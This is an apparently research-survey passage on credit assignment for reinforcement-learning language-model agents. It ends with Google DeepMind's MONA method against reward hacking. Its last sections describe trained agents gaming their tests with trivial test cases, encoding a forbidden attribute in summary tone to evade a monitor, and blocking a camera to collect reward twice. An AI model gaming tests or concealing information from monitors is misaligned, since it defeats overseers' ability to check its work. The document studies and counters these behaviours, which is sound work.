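If a program can restore the exact situation in which the agent made a choice, it can try a different action and compare the results. Both attempts then share every confounder present at that moment, including unknown ones. This is impossible with real customers but practical for a coding agent, because a program can copy its files and tools.

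In *Counterfactual Rollout Replay*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a coding agent by comparing some of its actions with alternatives. After each attempt, the program selects at most four steps at which the model was uncertain, preferring steps that edited files. For each one, it restores the files to their state at that step, has the model choose a different action and lets it continue to the end. An attempt counts as 1 if it passes the final tests and 0 if it fails. The original action's score is the result of the original attempt minus the result of the new one. All other steps get the usual group score.

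A 14-billion-parameter model trained with this method solved 41.7% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, a checked subset of SWE-bench. Training with GRPO for the same time on the same hardware gave 36.7%. The researchers trained only on tasks that behaved consistently when repeated, so the advantage may not extend to less predictable software.

Restoring the state removes confounders but not luck, because the model makes many random choices afterwards. Suppose one action leads to success 55% of the time and the alternative 45%. If a program runs each action once, only the better one succeeds in about 30% of such pairs, and the two tie in about 50%. In the remaining 20% or so, only the worse action succeeds, so the comparison gives credit with the wrong sign.

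*Same Luck, Different Choice* (Surio, Engel and colleagues, 2026) reduces this problem by using the same random numbers in both attempts. A language model uses random numbers to pick each token. If its search tool and the grading are predictable, those numbers and the model's choices determine the episode. The program reuses the numbers after the alternative action, matching them by turn and line so that a longer or shorter message doesn't shift them all. In the ideal case, the two attempts above would end differently only when the choice mattered. The better action would win 10% of the pairs, the worse one would win none, and the rest would be ties.

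Real attempts drift apart, because a different search result changes what the model reads next. Let ρ be the correlation between the two outcomes that the shared numbers produce. Surio and colleagues prove that

variance with shared luck = (1 − ρ) · variance with separate luck

They also prove that the average credit is correct however small ρ is. If the worse action rarely wins a pair, the number of pairs needed to find the sign of an effect Δ grows as 1/Δ instead of 1/Δ². An effect ten times smaller then needs ten times as many pairs instead of a hundred times as many.

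In their tests, a 3-billion-parameter model answered questions with up to four searches, and the average ρ was 0.57. They estimated the true effect of 1,036 decisions from 128 reruns each. Among decisions with an effect of at least 5 percentage points, credit had the wrong sign for 6.9% with shared luck, 21.7% with separate luck and 31.8% with GRPO. These percentages may not carry over to longer tasks, where attempts have more time to diverge, but the variance formula still holds.

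Restoring a language model's exact state is difficult. Many methods feed the earlier text back into the model and assume that this recreates its state. *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying* (2026) points out that the internal numbers differ slightly from the originals, because rounding depends on how the hardware groups its calculations. If two tokens are almost equally likely, this could change which one the model picks. The difference makes the shared luck less effective, but by the proof above it doesn't bias the credit.

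The program can also compare more than two attempts. *Credit Assignment with Resets in Language Model Reasoning* (2026) takes a failed answer, returns the model to a point within it and samples a group of new endings. One version picks the restart point at random. Another prompts the model to find its first mistake and restarts just before it, which helps only if the model can recognise the mistake.

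If the program can't restore the state, a language model can estimate what would have happened. Zhang describes a method called C3, which hypothetically replaces one turn with a default action and usually has a model estimate the result, so the credit is only as accurate as that estimate.

### Subtracting luck in hindsight

A program can also reduce the effect of luck without rerunning anything. In *Counterfactual Credit Assignment in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Mesnard, Weber and colleagues (2021) point out that ordinary policy-gradient methods credit actions "post hoc ergo propter hoc", as if whatever follows an action were caused by it. In their example, a beginner at soccer plays badly but wins because a teammate she has never met turns out to be excellent. Ordinary training would reinforce all the beginner's mistakes. A baseline fixed before the game can't help, because nobody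 knew then how good the teammate was.

Their remedy is a baseline that uses information from later in the episode:

score = G(t) − V(s, Φ)

Here Φ is the hindsight information, such as the teammate's skill, and V(s, Φ) is the expected return from state s given that information. The baseline adds no bias if Φ is independent of the action given the state, meaning that once the state is known, knowing Φ doesn't make the action easier to guess. Mesnard and colleagues prove that under this condition the score is, on average, at least as precise as one with an ordinary baseline.

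The backup example shows why the condition matters. Let Φ be whether the restore failed. The file read had no influence on Φ, so the read's baseline may use it. That baseline is −8 when the restore fails and 0 when it succeeds, which removes the loss from the read's score and reduces the score's standard deviation from 4 to 0. But for the deletion, Φ reveals what the agent did. The baseline would be −2.62 after every deletion, exactly cancelling the blame, so the agent would learn nothing from the loss.

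In practice, one network reads the whole episode and produces Φ, and a second predicts the action from Φ and the state. Training rewards the first network when Φ helps predict the return and penalises it when the second network predicts the action better than the policy's own probabilities do.

Mesnard and colleagues tested this on a simple task in which the agent had to match a number between −10 and 10. They added random noise to the reward and afterwards gave the agent a signal that mixed its action, the target and the noise. As the noise grew, ordinary policy-gradient training got much worse, while the hindsight method hardly changed. With very little noise, the hindsight method did worse than ordinary training because some information about the action had leaked into Φ, so the method attributed part of the action's effect to luck. Weakening the penalty for leaks made performance much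 worse.

They also made the key-to-door task harder. Between picking up the key and opening the door, the agent could collect ten apples, which were either all worth 1 or all worth 10 in a given episode. If the two values are equally likely, an agent that collects every apple gets a total of 10 or 100 from them, with a standard deviation of 45, while opening the door adds only 1. Ordinary training with a critic took about three billion steps to open the door 80% of the time. The hindsight method learned the task quickly and reliably, and also beat two versions of a related technique, hindsight credit assignment. When apples were always worth 1, ordinary training also solved the task.

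This method requires on-policy data but no simulator. It reduces noise in the agent's own experience but doesn't correct confounding in logged data.

### Dividing the credit among actions

Changing one action at a time can be misleading when a result depends on several actions. If the agent picks up a key and later opens a door for a reward of 1, changing either action alone loses the whole reward. Each action then appears to be worth 1, although the total reward is only 1.

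*Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026) divides the credit using the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a group's earnings among its members. The method replaces a set of actions Z with fresh choices from the policy and simulates the result. Let f(Z) be the original outcome minus the simulated one. An action's credit is the change in f when that action is added to the set, averaged over all orders in which the actions could be added.

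Suppose the fresh choices never pick up the key or open the door. Then f is 1 whether the program replaces the key action, the door action or both. Whichever action is replaced first changes f by 1 and the other changes it by 0, so each gets a credit of 0.5. The credit doesn't depend on how long ago the agent picked up the key. This gives equally necessary actions equal credit, as Schubert demanded.

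In the random version of the backup example, without discounting, the expected credit is −5 for a deletion and 0 for the read. The deletion doesn't get the full −10 because the policy would have deleted the backup half of the time anyway. Shapley credit therefore depends on what the agent is compared with. When the comparison is the current policy, the credits give the same average update as the full outcome, with less noise.

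The noise falls because the program reuses the recorded random events as long as the simulated episode has the same state and action as the original, and draws new ones where they differ. There are too many possible sets to try them all, but one random set gives a rough estimate of the credit for every action at once.

In one 100-step test, the first action chose between a skill branch and a luck branch. On the skill branch, the last action earned 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. On the luck branch, a coin flip early in the episode decided whether the agent got a reward of about 1. No other action had any effect. The best policy was to choose skill and then get the last action right, which earned twice the coin flip's average reward.

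Without added noise, several other methods matched or outperformed Shapley credit. When every reward had random noise with a standard deviation of 3, Shapley credit outperformed all ten other methods. PPO and REINFORCE, a simpler policy-gradient method, both failed.

No single window would suit both choices in the noisy version. The last action has an immediate effect of 1, so with w = 0, measuring it with a standard error of half its size would take 72 episodes of each kind. The benefit of the first action can arrive almost 100 steps later. A window that long accumulates noise with a standard deviation of about 29, so measuring the benefit of choosing skill with the same relative precision would take roughly 30,000 episodes of each kind, but the researchers allowed 3,000 in total.

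In another test, called Fork, only the first of 100 actions mattered, and the noise at each step had a standard deviation of 10. Shapley credit found the best policy in 100% of runs, compared with about 58% for REINFORCE and 5% for PPO. It needed about a quarter as many episodes as PPO, but each episode took twice as many steps because of the extra simulation, so it used about half as many steps in total.

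The trade-off was less favourable in a task where the agent had to make up to 25 correct choices in a row while shortcuts offered half the reward. The program simulated 16 alternatives for every episode. It was the only method that still worked well with more than 10 choices, but it didn't save simulation steps overall. It also had to replay the most important parts of past episodes, and its performance fell on the longest chains because random replacements almost always broke the sequence.

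Li, Lee and Bareinboim tested learning only in small artificial environments. Their method needs a simulator that can return to earlier states, and it assumes that luck is independent from step to step. A slow server that spoils a whole episode would violate this assumption unless the simulator included the server's speed in its state.

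## Crediting effects that arrive after the window

Shapley credit can link an effect to an action taken a hundred steps earlier, but it needs a simulator that can return to earlier states. Without one, the obvious way to capture late effects is a longer window, though each added reward adds noise, and decay reduces that noise only by also shrinking the late rewards.

A long window also delays learning if the program trains the agent while it acts. If every step is a ten-minute test run, a window of 99 later steps delays each score by more than 16 hours. By then the agent may be following a different policy.

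Some effects come after the episode has ended. A coding agent's episode might end when the tests pass, but a bug the agent introduced might crash a customer's system a month later. No window over the episode's rewards can include that crash. The developers can add the crash to the stored episode once they hear of it, or train a model on older cases to predict such crashes. Either way, someone has to record late outcomes for at least some episodes, because none of the methods below can credit an outcome that never enters the data.

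### Moving the reward to the action that earned it

Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, move the reward instead of stretching the window. Their method works as follows:

1. Collect complete episodes and record the return of each.
2. Train a network that reads an episode step by step to predict the final return from the states and actions so far.
3. Replace the original rewards. Each step now earns the change in the prediction from the step before.
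4. Train the policy on the new rewards, and keep updating the predictor as the policy changes.

With γ = 1, an accurate predictor assigns credit for the deleted backup just as an accurate critic does. The deletion receives −10 immediately, and the file read and the failed restore receive 0, so even a window of w = 0 is enough to assign the penalty to the deletion.

RUDDER's predictor learns directly from final returns and takes the whole history as input, whereas a critic often learns partly from its own predictions and takes only the current state. The predictor can therefore account for the deletion even if no later observation shows that the backup is gone.

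Arjona-Medina and colleagues prove when the redistribution is perfect. The expected new reward must equal the difference between consecutive Q-values:

E[new reward at step t] = Q(sₜ, aₜ) − Q(sₜ₋₁, aₜ₋₁)

After any action, the expected sum of later rewards is then zero, so a learner can compare actions in a state by averaging each action's immediate rewards.

An imperfect redistribution still leaves the best policy unchanged if the new rewards in every episode add up to the original return. A program can ensure this by adding the predictor's remaining error to the reward at the last step. But the guarantee holds only for the full, undiscounted return. Suppose the predictor lowers its estimate of the return at step 7, when the agent reads a file that mentions the missing backup, instead of at the deletion. A learner that uses full returns can still find the best policy, while one with w =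 0 penalizes the read and not the deletion.

The same paper contains a theorem on why delay makes learning harder for standard learning methods. For methods that update each prediction from the next one, the number of updates needed to correct the initial error grows exponentially with the delay. For methods that use complete returns, the number of states that a delayed reward affects can grow exponentially with the delay.

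A reward can take many episodes to affect the predictions for earlier states. Suppose an agent always passes through the same chain of states and earns 1 at the end. Every prediction starts at zero, and each one is the running average of the next state's predictions in earlier episodes. The last state's prediction is correct after one episode. The prediction six steps earlier takes about 430 episodes to reach half its correct value, and the one twelve steps earlier takes about 176,000.

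The number of episodes needed depends heavily on the learning rate. With a fixed rate of 0.1 instead of a running average, the same chain needs only about 67 and 127 episodes, and the number grows roughly in proportion to the delay. However, with a fixed rate, the predictions never fully settle if rewards are random.

On artificial tasks with delayed rewards, RUDDER learned significantly faster than methods based on complete returns and exponentially faster than temporal-difference learning with traces, tree search and reward shaping. On Atari games, adding it to PPO improved scores, most clearly in games with delayed rewards.

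The predictor can fail in a way that Arjona-Medina and colleagues call explaining away. If the last state contains everything that determines the reward, including the fact that the backup is missing, the predictor can predict the outcome from that state without using the deletion, which then gets no credit. There is also no general proof that the whole procedure finds the best policy, because the predictor and the policy can settle into a stable combination that isn't optimal.

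Zhang describes SPA-RL (2025), a simpler successor for language-model agents. A small network estimates the agent's progress on a scale from 0 to 1, and each turn is credited with the increase in that estimate.

### When added rewards leave the best policy unchanged

Potential-based shaping keeps the original rewards and adds new ones. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell published a condition under which the additions cannot change which policy is best. The designer chooses a potential Φ(s), a number that rates each state, and adds to every step

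F = γ · Φ(next state) − Φ(current state)

Over an episode of T steps, the discounted additions cancel except at the two ends:

γᵀ · Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

If the potential is zero when the episode ends, only −Φ(first state) remains. The agent can't influence that number, so every policy's return from that state changes by the same amount.

The factor γ in the formula is easy to forget, but without it an agent can gain reward by repeatedly doing and undoing an action. Suppose the reward is the plain change in potential, future rewards are discounted at γ = 0.95, and setting an alarm raises the potential from 0 to 1. An agent that sets the alarm and cancels it one step later receives 1 and then −1, which is discounted to −0.95, for a net gain of 0.05. With the correct formula, it receives 0.95 and then −1, which is again discounted to −0.95, so it gains nothing.

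ProCredit's progress rewards don't return to zero at the end of the episode, so an attempt that completes two of three changes keeps its partial credit. Partial progress then becomes part of the goal alongside success, which may be what the designer wants.

A window also breaks the guarantee. Over a windowed return, the discounted additions sum to γʷ⁺¹ · Φ(t+w+1) − Φ(t), where Φ(t) is the potential at the start of step t. Adding this to the windowed return gives the n-step return minus a baseline, with Φ as the critic. A bad potential can therefore make the wrong action look best, just as a bad critic can.

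Arjona-Medina and colleagues object that shaping keeps the original delayed reward, so learning can remain exponentially slow. The objection is fair if a designer fixes the potential in advance. But if Φ equalled the current policy's expected return, shaping would also remove the delay. Φ would already include the expected late reward, and when that reward arrived, Φ would drop to zero. On average, this drop would cancel the reward.

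### Crediting by relevance instead of time

Hindsight credit assignment, which Harutyunyan and colleagues introduced in 2019, doesn't use the delay to decide how much credit an action deserves. It asks how much likelier the action looks once the outcome is known:

ρ = h(a | s, outcome) / π(a | s)

Here π is the policy's probability of taking action a in state s, and h is the probability that it took that action, given how the episode turned out. Suppose a coding agent consults the documentation in 20% of its attempts. It succeeds in 60% of those and 35% of the others, for an overall success rate of 40%.

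| Action | Usual probability | Probability among successes | Ratio ρ | ρ × overall success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| consults the documentation | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.5 | 60% |
| does not consult it | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.875 | 35% |

Multiplying the ratio by the overall success rate gives the success rate after each action. An action that makes no difference has a ratio of 1, even if it comes right before the reward.

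The original method trains a separate model to estimate h. This is hard for a language model, whose possible actions include every message it could write. Tan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Hindsight Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, use the agent's own model instead. Their method, HCAPO, has four steps:

1. Add the successful final state to the prompt and have the model compute how likely each recorded action now is. It doesn't have to write anything new.
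2. Average the log-probabilities of the tokens in each action and convert the result into a hindsight score.
3. Divide this score by the mean score of all actions in the attempt, and limit the result to a fixed range.
4. Multiply it by the attempt's discounted return, normalise it across the group and add it to the usual GRPO score. In successful attempts, negative hindsight signals count as zero.

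Step 3 departs from the theory. The ratio should compare an action's probability with and without knowledge of the outcome, but HCAPO compares the probability with that knowledge to the mean across the actions in the attempt. If that mean is 0.76, a routine action with a probability of 0.95 either way gets a ratio of 1.25 instead of 1, and a pivotal action whose probability rises from 0.2 to 0.3 gets 0.39 instead of 1.5.

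Step 4 would exaggerate differences even if the ratios were exact. The theory multiplies the ratio by the average return over all attempts from that state, whichever action the agent took. HCAPO multiplies it by the return of an attempt that took the action, so it counts the same evidence twice. Without discounting, consulting the documentation would score 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9 on average instead of 0.6, and not consulting it would score 0.31 instead of 0.35, so the two actions would still be ranked correctly.

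Tan and colleagues tested HCAPO on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and WebShop, a simulated online shop. These are the success rates with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model:

| Method | ALFWorld | WebShop |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 77.6% | 66.1% |
| GiGPO | 90.8% | 72.8% |
| HCAPO | 91.4% | 73.8% |

GiGPO compares actions taken after the same observation in different attempts, and uses no hindsight. HCAPO outperforms GiGPO by less than the variation between training runs, so most of HCAPO's gain over GRPO seems achievable without hindsight. Tan and colleagues took the GRPO and GiGPO figures from an earlier paper and used the same settings as that paper.

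HCAPO has an optional step that spreads each hindsight score over neighbouring turns, which raised its result on ALFWorld to 96.9%. Closeness in time therefore still seems to be useful for assigning credit, even in a method designed not to rely on it. Computing the hindsight scores took 8.3% of the training time. Their quality depends on how well the model judges its own actions, and the prompt used to compute them reveals the outcome, which makes it unlike anything the agent normally sees.

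### A reward for each tool call

*TRACE* (Tao, Peng and colleagues, 2026) introduces a reward for agents that search for answers, trained on questions whose correct answers are known. After every tool call, a frozen copy of the original model computes its own probability of writing the correct answer, given the transcript so far. Because the copy is frozen, the measure stays the same throughout training.

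Let dₖ be the gap that remains after k tool calls. It is the negative average log-probability of the answer's tokens, plus a small constant that keeps it above zero. The k-th call earns

δₖ = ln(dₖ₋₁ / dₖ)

Halving the gap gives a reward of 0.69, leaving it unchanged gives zero, and widening it gives a negative reward. In two examples from the paper, a tool call raised the log-probability by about 3.55. One call raised it from −5.12 to −1.57 and received a reward of 1.18, while the other raised it from −10.66 to −7.11 and received only 0.41 because most of the gap remained.

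These rewards add up to ln(d₀ / d_T), where T is the number of tool calls, so an agent can't raise the total with redundant calls. They have the same form as potential-based shaping with γ = 1, except that the potential isn't zero at the end.

A search often only lists the page that the next call opens, so Tao and colleagues take a weighted average of each call's reward and those of the next two calls, with weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64. This is a windowed return with w = 2 and γ = 0.8, divided by the total weight. Calls near the end also receive a share of the final outcome score. The program then multiplies the turn's credit by 0.2 and adds the result to the GRPO score.

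The window again gives bystanders credit for progress they didn't cause. In one attempt, the agent had to find the former name of a database company. Its fourth and fifth calls earned −0.14 and +0.43. The sixth, a reworded search, found the name and earned 5.44. After averaging, but before the outcome's share is included, the three calls have credits of about 1.5, 2.0 and 3.0. The fourth call gets half as much credit as the search that found the name, although it had moved the agent slightly further from the answer.

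The window still seems to help on balance. On BrowseComp-Plus, a set of difficult search questions with a fixed collection of documents, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 30.0% without the turn rewards. Two moderate window lengths gave 34.7% and 35.6%, but the longest window tested gave 28.9%. Tao and colleagues suggest the longest window added noise from loosely related later calls.

With the best settings, TRACE also raised the average score on four search benchmarks from 29.5% to 34.0% for this model, and from 32.5% to 38.1% for a 30-billion-parameter model. The ablations come from single training runs, so differences of a point or two mean little.

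TRACE needs a short answer that the developers know in advance. Many patches can fix the same bug, so the probability of one particular patch would be a poor measure of a coding agent's progress. Tao and colleagues suggest using signals from running the code instead.

### Rescaling credit without a new reward

Other methods keep the outcome as the only source of reward and change how strongly it counts at each turn. GACA, from *Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026), mixes two existing scores:

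score = (1 − m) · attempt score + m · step score

The attempt score is the same for the whole attempt, as in GRPO, apart from a penalty for invalid actions. The step score comes from GiGPO's comparison of actions after the same observation. It is more specific, but noisy when few attempts share that observation. GACA gives the step score more weight when the agent's message was surprising. If c is the message's average negative log-probability per token divided by the mean for the attempt, then

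m = 0.5 + 0.25c, up to a maximum of 1

A message of average surprise gives m = 0.75. The program already has the probabilities, so the extra calculation takes 0.09 seconds in a training iteration of about 372 seconds.

A 1.5-billion-parameter model reached these success rates on ALFWorld:

| Weight on the step score | Success |
|---|---|
| 0 (attempt score only) | 85.9% |
| 0.5 | 93.1% |
| 0.75 | 92.4% |
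| 1 (step score only) | 84.6% |
| adapted to surprise | 96.9% |
| adapted weights, shuffled within each attempt | 88.5% |

The shuffled version uses the same set of weights in each attempt but assigns them to the wrong turns. Its poor result suggests that surprise helps identify where the finer score is useful. The evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because 96.9% is the best of 60 checkpoints from one training run. The final checkpoint reached 96.1%.

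A surprising turn also isn't necessarily an important one. In a separate test, the agent chose different actions on repeated tries 17.9% of the time at the more surprising of two turns, compared with 10.4% at the other. This shows that the agent was less settled at the more surprising turn, but it doesn't show that the choice affected the outcome.

Yin, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Credit*, let the agent point out its own important turns. Long searches overflow the model's context, so the agent regularly replaces the history with a summary. In each summary it has to cite the turns that supplied critical evidence. The program then checks the citations against other attempts at the same question, treating two searches as equivalent if they found largely the same documents:

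- In a successful attempt, a cited turn normally gets extra credit. It gets more if at least two successful attempts cite a matching turn and no failed attempt does.
- If both successful and failed attempts cite a matching turn, the extra credit disappears.
- In a failed attempt, a cited turn can get extra blame if at least two failed attempts cite a matching turn and no successful one does.

On BrowseComp-Plus, Yin and colleagues compared the full method with versions that lacked one part:

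| Version | Qwen3, 32 billion | Qwen3, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| full method | 47.0% | 40.6% |
| no comparison between attempts | 41.0% | 28.9% |
| no extra blame for repeated failures | 34.9% | 26.5% |
| all turns instead of cited ones | 42.2% | 27.7% |
| random turns instead of cited ones | 38.6% | 32.5% |
| summaries with equal credit for all turns | 36.9% | 32.1% |
| GRPO, no summaries | 33.3% | 27.7% |

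The summaries with equal credit come from another method, SUPO, and are the fairest comparison because part of the lead over GRPO comes from summarising. For the smaller model, using the agent's citations without comparing them against other attempts did worse than using random turns with that comparison, so the citations were of little use until the program had checked them. The test set had only 83 questions, so the larger model's lead of 5.6 points over the best rival method amounts to about five questions.

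Self-Credit multiplies an attempt's score by a positive weight, so every turn of a failed attempt gets a negative score. It therefore penalizes a useful search if the agent later gives a wrong answer. TRACE can reward that search because it uses the frozen model to measure progress, even when the attempt fails.

### How long the tested episodes were

In the April 2026 survey, updated in July, Zhang reports that researchers had evaluated credit assignment methods on episodes of 5 to 30 turns. Typical ALFWorld and WebShop episodes last 5 to 20 turns, while many software and desktop agents take 50 to 100.

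Episodes can be much shorter than their turn limits suggest. GACA's experiments allowed up to 50 steps in ALFWorld and 15 in WebShop, but HCAPO's trained agents needed only about 5.8 steps in WebShop, compared with 7.8 for GRPO. TRACE allowed 60 tool calls in training, but the 830 evaluation attempts that Tao and colleagues analysed contained 3,742 calls, an average of 4.5 per attempt. A window of three calls covers two thirds of an attempt of that average length, but only a twentieth of one with 60 calls.

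Self-Credit's agents ran longer, averaging 39 turns with the larger model and 38 with the smaller one. The command-line tasks in Wei and colleagues' experiments ran for up to 64 turns. The evidence therefore covers episodes of several dozen turns, but not agents that work for hundreds of turns or effects that appear after the episode.

### When the predicted reward parts from the outcome

A predicted reward is useful only if it rises and falls with the real outcome. In the 830 attempts, the total of TRACE's one-step rewards correlated with final success at 0.71, so it accounted for about half of its variation. Giving the turn rewards more weight first raised accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus from 33.6% to 35.6%, but raising the weight further lowered it to 31.1%.

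One failed attempt shows how the two can diverge. The agent had to count how many of three women shared a certain surname, and the transcript already pointed to the correct answer, 2. The agent then searched an incomplete page for the name "Bush" and found no match. The probability of the correct answer fell sharply, the search received −4.05, and the agent answered 0. The search was a reasonable check, and the mistake was to treat a missing match as proof, yet Tao and colleagues consider this a success in locating the mistake. An agent that is often penalized for such checks could learn to stop making them.

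The smaller model in *Self-Credit* had the opposite problem. Without extra blame for repeated failures, it searched too much and never learned to commit to an answer. Yin and colleagues think the extra credit for cited turns encouraged the searching. The model's accuracy was 26.5%, slightly below that of plain GRPO, which gives no credit to individual turns.

Adding up step rewards can also favor a long, wrong solution over a short, correct one. A solution with nine harmless steps rated 0.9 and one fatal error rated 0.1 totals 8.2, while a correct solution with five steps rated 0.95 totals only 4.75. Zhang describes PURE (2025), which scores a chain of reasoning by its worst remaining step instead of the sum. By that measure, the wrong solution scores 0.1 and the correct one scores 0.95.

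Predictors also go out of date. RUDDER's network learns from episodes that earlier policies produced, and a new policy may reach situations in which the network's predictions are wrong. Adding the remaining error to the reward at the end keeps each episode's total correct, but a short window can exclude that correction from the returns of early actions that the predictor got wrong. Developers can detect the problem by tracking real success separately from predicted rewards. If predicted rewards keep rising while success stays flat, the agent is learning to exploit the predictor's errors.

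## Shortening the horizon on purpose to prevent reward hacking

Exploiting a predictor's errors is one form of reward hacking, which means earning high reward in a way the designers did not want. Some hacks take a single action, but others need an early action that earns little by itself and makes an unearned reward possible later. Training reinforces that early action only if the later reward arrives before the window closes. Otherwise the action gets no credit, just as deleting the backup got no blame. A designer might therefore shorten the window on purpose.

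In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) of Google DeepMind take this to the limit and score each step by its own reward alone, so w = 0. The name stands for "Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval". Immediate rewards alone would teach the agent nothing about the future, so the foresight comes from an overseer, a person or a model that judges how useful each step looks for the rest of the task:

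score(t) = r(t) + approval(t)

The overseer makes this judgement without seeing how the step turned out. The program records whole episodes as usual, splits them into one-step episodes, adds the approval and then makes an ordinary policy-gradient update.

### A two-step example

Suppose a model writes tests for a programming problem and then writes code that has to pass them. A rater scores the tests, and this rating counts a tenth as much as the share of tests the code passes. With invented ratings, the first step gets these scores:

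| | Thorough tests | Trivial tests |
|---|---|---|
| Reward for the tests | 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09 | 0.1 × 0.6 = 0.06 |
| Reward for the code | 0.70 | 1.00 |
| First step's score, ordinary training (γ = 1) | 0.79 | **1.06** |
| First step's score, MONA | **0.09** | 0.06 |

Ordinary training reinforces the trivial tests because they make the second step easy. MONA reinforces the thorough tests as long as the rater slightly prefers them, even if the rater doesn't discover the scheme.

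Decay is a poor substitute for the cut-off here, because the thorough tests get the higher return only if 0.09 + 0.7γ > 0.06 + γ, which requires γ < 0.1.

If the rater approved equally of actions that prepare for a hack and actions that don't, MONA would give the model no reason to prefer either, and its choice would depend on the tendencies it started with. Daniel Filan raised this objection in an interview with David Lindner, who co-wrote the MONA paper (*David Lindner on Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval*, Filan, 2025). Lindner replied that a realistic overseer would probably find the preparation odd and rate it lower.

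### Three experiments

Farquhar and colleagues first tried this coding task with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google language model. A second copy of the model rated ten tests for correctness but not for how much of the problem they covered. The researchers told the model to act like a bad programmer, because it was already too good at such problems to show much improvement. Both training methods used the same rewards and ran with ten random seeds each.

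After about 500 training steps, the ordinary agent was repeating one easy test ten times and writing code that passed it without solving the problem. It earned more measured reward than the MONA agent but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. Rewarding individual steps is therefore not enough to prevent such hacks if training still adds up the rewards.

In the second task, a model summarised a loan application and then accepted or rejected it based only on the summary. The researchers built the data so that cash flow indicated the right decision 70% of the time and nationality always did. They wanted the model to ignore nationality, and a monitor penalised any mention of it in the summary. The reward was 1 for a right decision and −1 for a wrong one, so the best possible average without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

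The ordinary agent scored nearly perfectly while rarely triggering the monitor. When the researchers changed only the nationality in an application, the agent's score fell sharply, so its decisions depended on nationality. The tone of its summaries carried the hidden information. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made no difference to its score.

The monitor doesn't seem to have caused the concealment. In one run, the researchers accidentally rewarded mentions of nationality, and the ordinary agent still hid it. They suspect the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training.

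In the third task, Camera Dropbox, the agent is supposed to push one box into a hole on a small grid. A camera ends the episode when it detects a box going in, but the agent can collect the reward twice by blocking the camera first. Here the approval came from a policy that already performed the task as intended, so this overseer was much better informed than most real ones would be.

*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), by an independent researcher, reports the final rates from the data Google DeepMind released. With PPO, the agent hacked the reward in 91.5% of episodes under ordinary training and in none under MONA. The MONA agent did the task as intended 99.9% of the time. These figures confirm the published result but don't come from new full-length training runs.

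Farquhar and colleagues tested whether MONA worked only because its agents never came across the hack. They started training from a policy that always hacked, and MONA removed the behaviour in about as many steps as it needed to learn the task from scratch.

A fourth experiment, in which two agents bid against each other in a series of auctions, was inconclusive. The researchers expected ordinary training to teach the agents to collude. With ordinary training, the agents tried colluding but settled on the same competitive bidding as under MONA.

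Together these results are good evidence that cutting off later rewards can stop a hack that ordinary training reinforces. They provide much less evidence about the downsides in practical work, because the researchers designed the tasks to make hacking easy to observe, and both successful language-model tasks had only two steps. In the interview with Filan, Lindner named more realistic tests as the follow-up he most wanted to see.

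### Between one step and the whole episode

A designer can also let the agent look a few steps ahead by adding up the rewards inside a short window and leaving the overseer to judge the rest. This is an n-step return with the overseer's judgement in place of the critic's prediction. The replacement matters for safety because a critic learns from outcomes, so however short the window, it would come to predict the unearned reward and credit it to the steps that prepared for it. RUDDER would do the same when it moves rewards to earlier steps, and GRPO's score for the whole attempt already includes the unearned reward. In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah therefore rule out approval that a program computes from results.

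In Camera Dropbox, Farquhar and colleagues varied the horizon from one step to the full 50. With perfect approval, one step was enough. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task reliably, but lengthening the horizon further led it to hack. Even with large errors, some intermediate horizons gave good performance without hacking. With no approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to learn the task, though it hacked less than with very noisy approval.

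The safe horizon also depended on how complicated the hack was. In tests where the agent needed one, two or three boxes to block the camera, the horizon could safely be longer when the hack required more boxes. Outside a toy world, the designer doesn't know how many steps the shortest hack takes and has to guess cautiously.

Even a window correctly set shorter than a hack may not prevent it, because the agent can stumble into the hack if the preparation happens to pay off early. A longer horizon can also reduce reward. Farquhar and colleagues construct a three-step task in which an agent that looks one step ahead earns 91 and an agent that looks two steps ahead loses 91. Once the window covers more than one step, later rewards also change what the agent does next, which changes the rewards inside earlier windows. The researchers expect this indirect influence to be milder than ordinary training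 but find it hard to predict.

### What the overseer can and can't judge

Farquhar and colleagues prove that the MONA objective gives an agent no incentive to control later states or rewards. The agent still has an incentive to influence the current reward and the overseer's approval, so it can gain by making a bad step look good. In the coding task, for example, some agents wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer. The researchers discouraged this with a penalty for long code, but MONA itself doesn't prevent hacks that fit into one step.

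The approval can also reintroduce multi-step hacks. In one version of the loan task, the program based its approval of a summary on the decision a frozen model made after reading it. The agent learned to sway the frozen model through the summary's tone, and nationality affected decisions again. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that approval should depend on whether the plan seems good to the overseer. The more it depends on real or simulated outcomes, the closer MONA comes to ordinary training.

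Filan points out that partial foresight may be worse than none. An overseer who doesn't see that a step leads to high reward won't approve it for that reason, and one who sees the whole scheme will reject it. The dangerous overseer predicts the high reward but misses the bad way the agent gets it. Lindner thinks a person who thinks a plan through is unlikely to make this mistake, but agrees that it could happen with a prediction market, where traders bet on the result. Some traders might notice the hack and bid up the price without telling anyone why.

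MONA also limits an agent's ability, because it doesn't reinforce a brilliant plan if the overseer can't see its merit. The standard example is move 37 in AlphaGo's second game against the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, which baffled experts at the time. Farquhar and colleagues think an agent trained with MONA would have had great difficulty finding it. Filan is less pessimistic, because the commentators soon began to see the point of the move, and many other surprising computer moves make sense once you look about ten moves ahead.

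An agent trained with MONA can still outperform its overseer, since people often recognise good ideas they wouldn't have had themselves. If the approval for each step equals the return an expert would expect to achieve after it, an agent that takes the highest-scoring action in every state does at least as well as the expert. Filan suggests measuring the gain by training a Go program on the judgement of a strong amateur.

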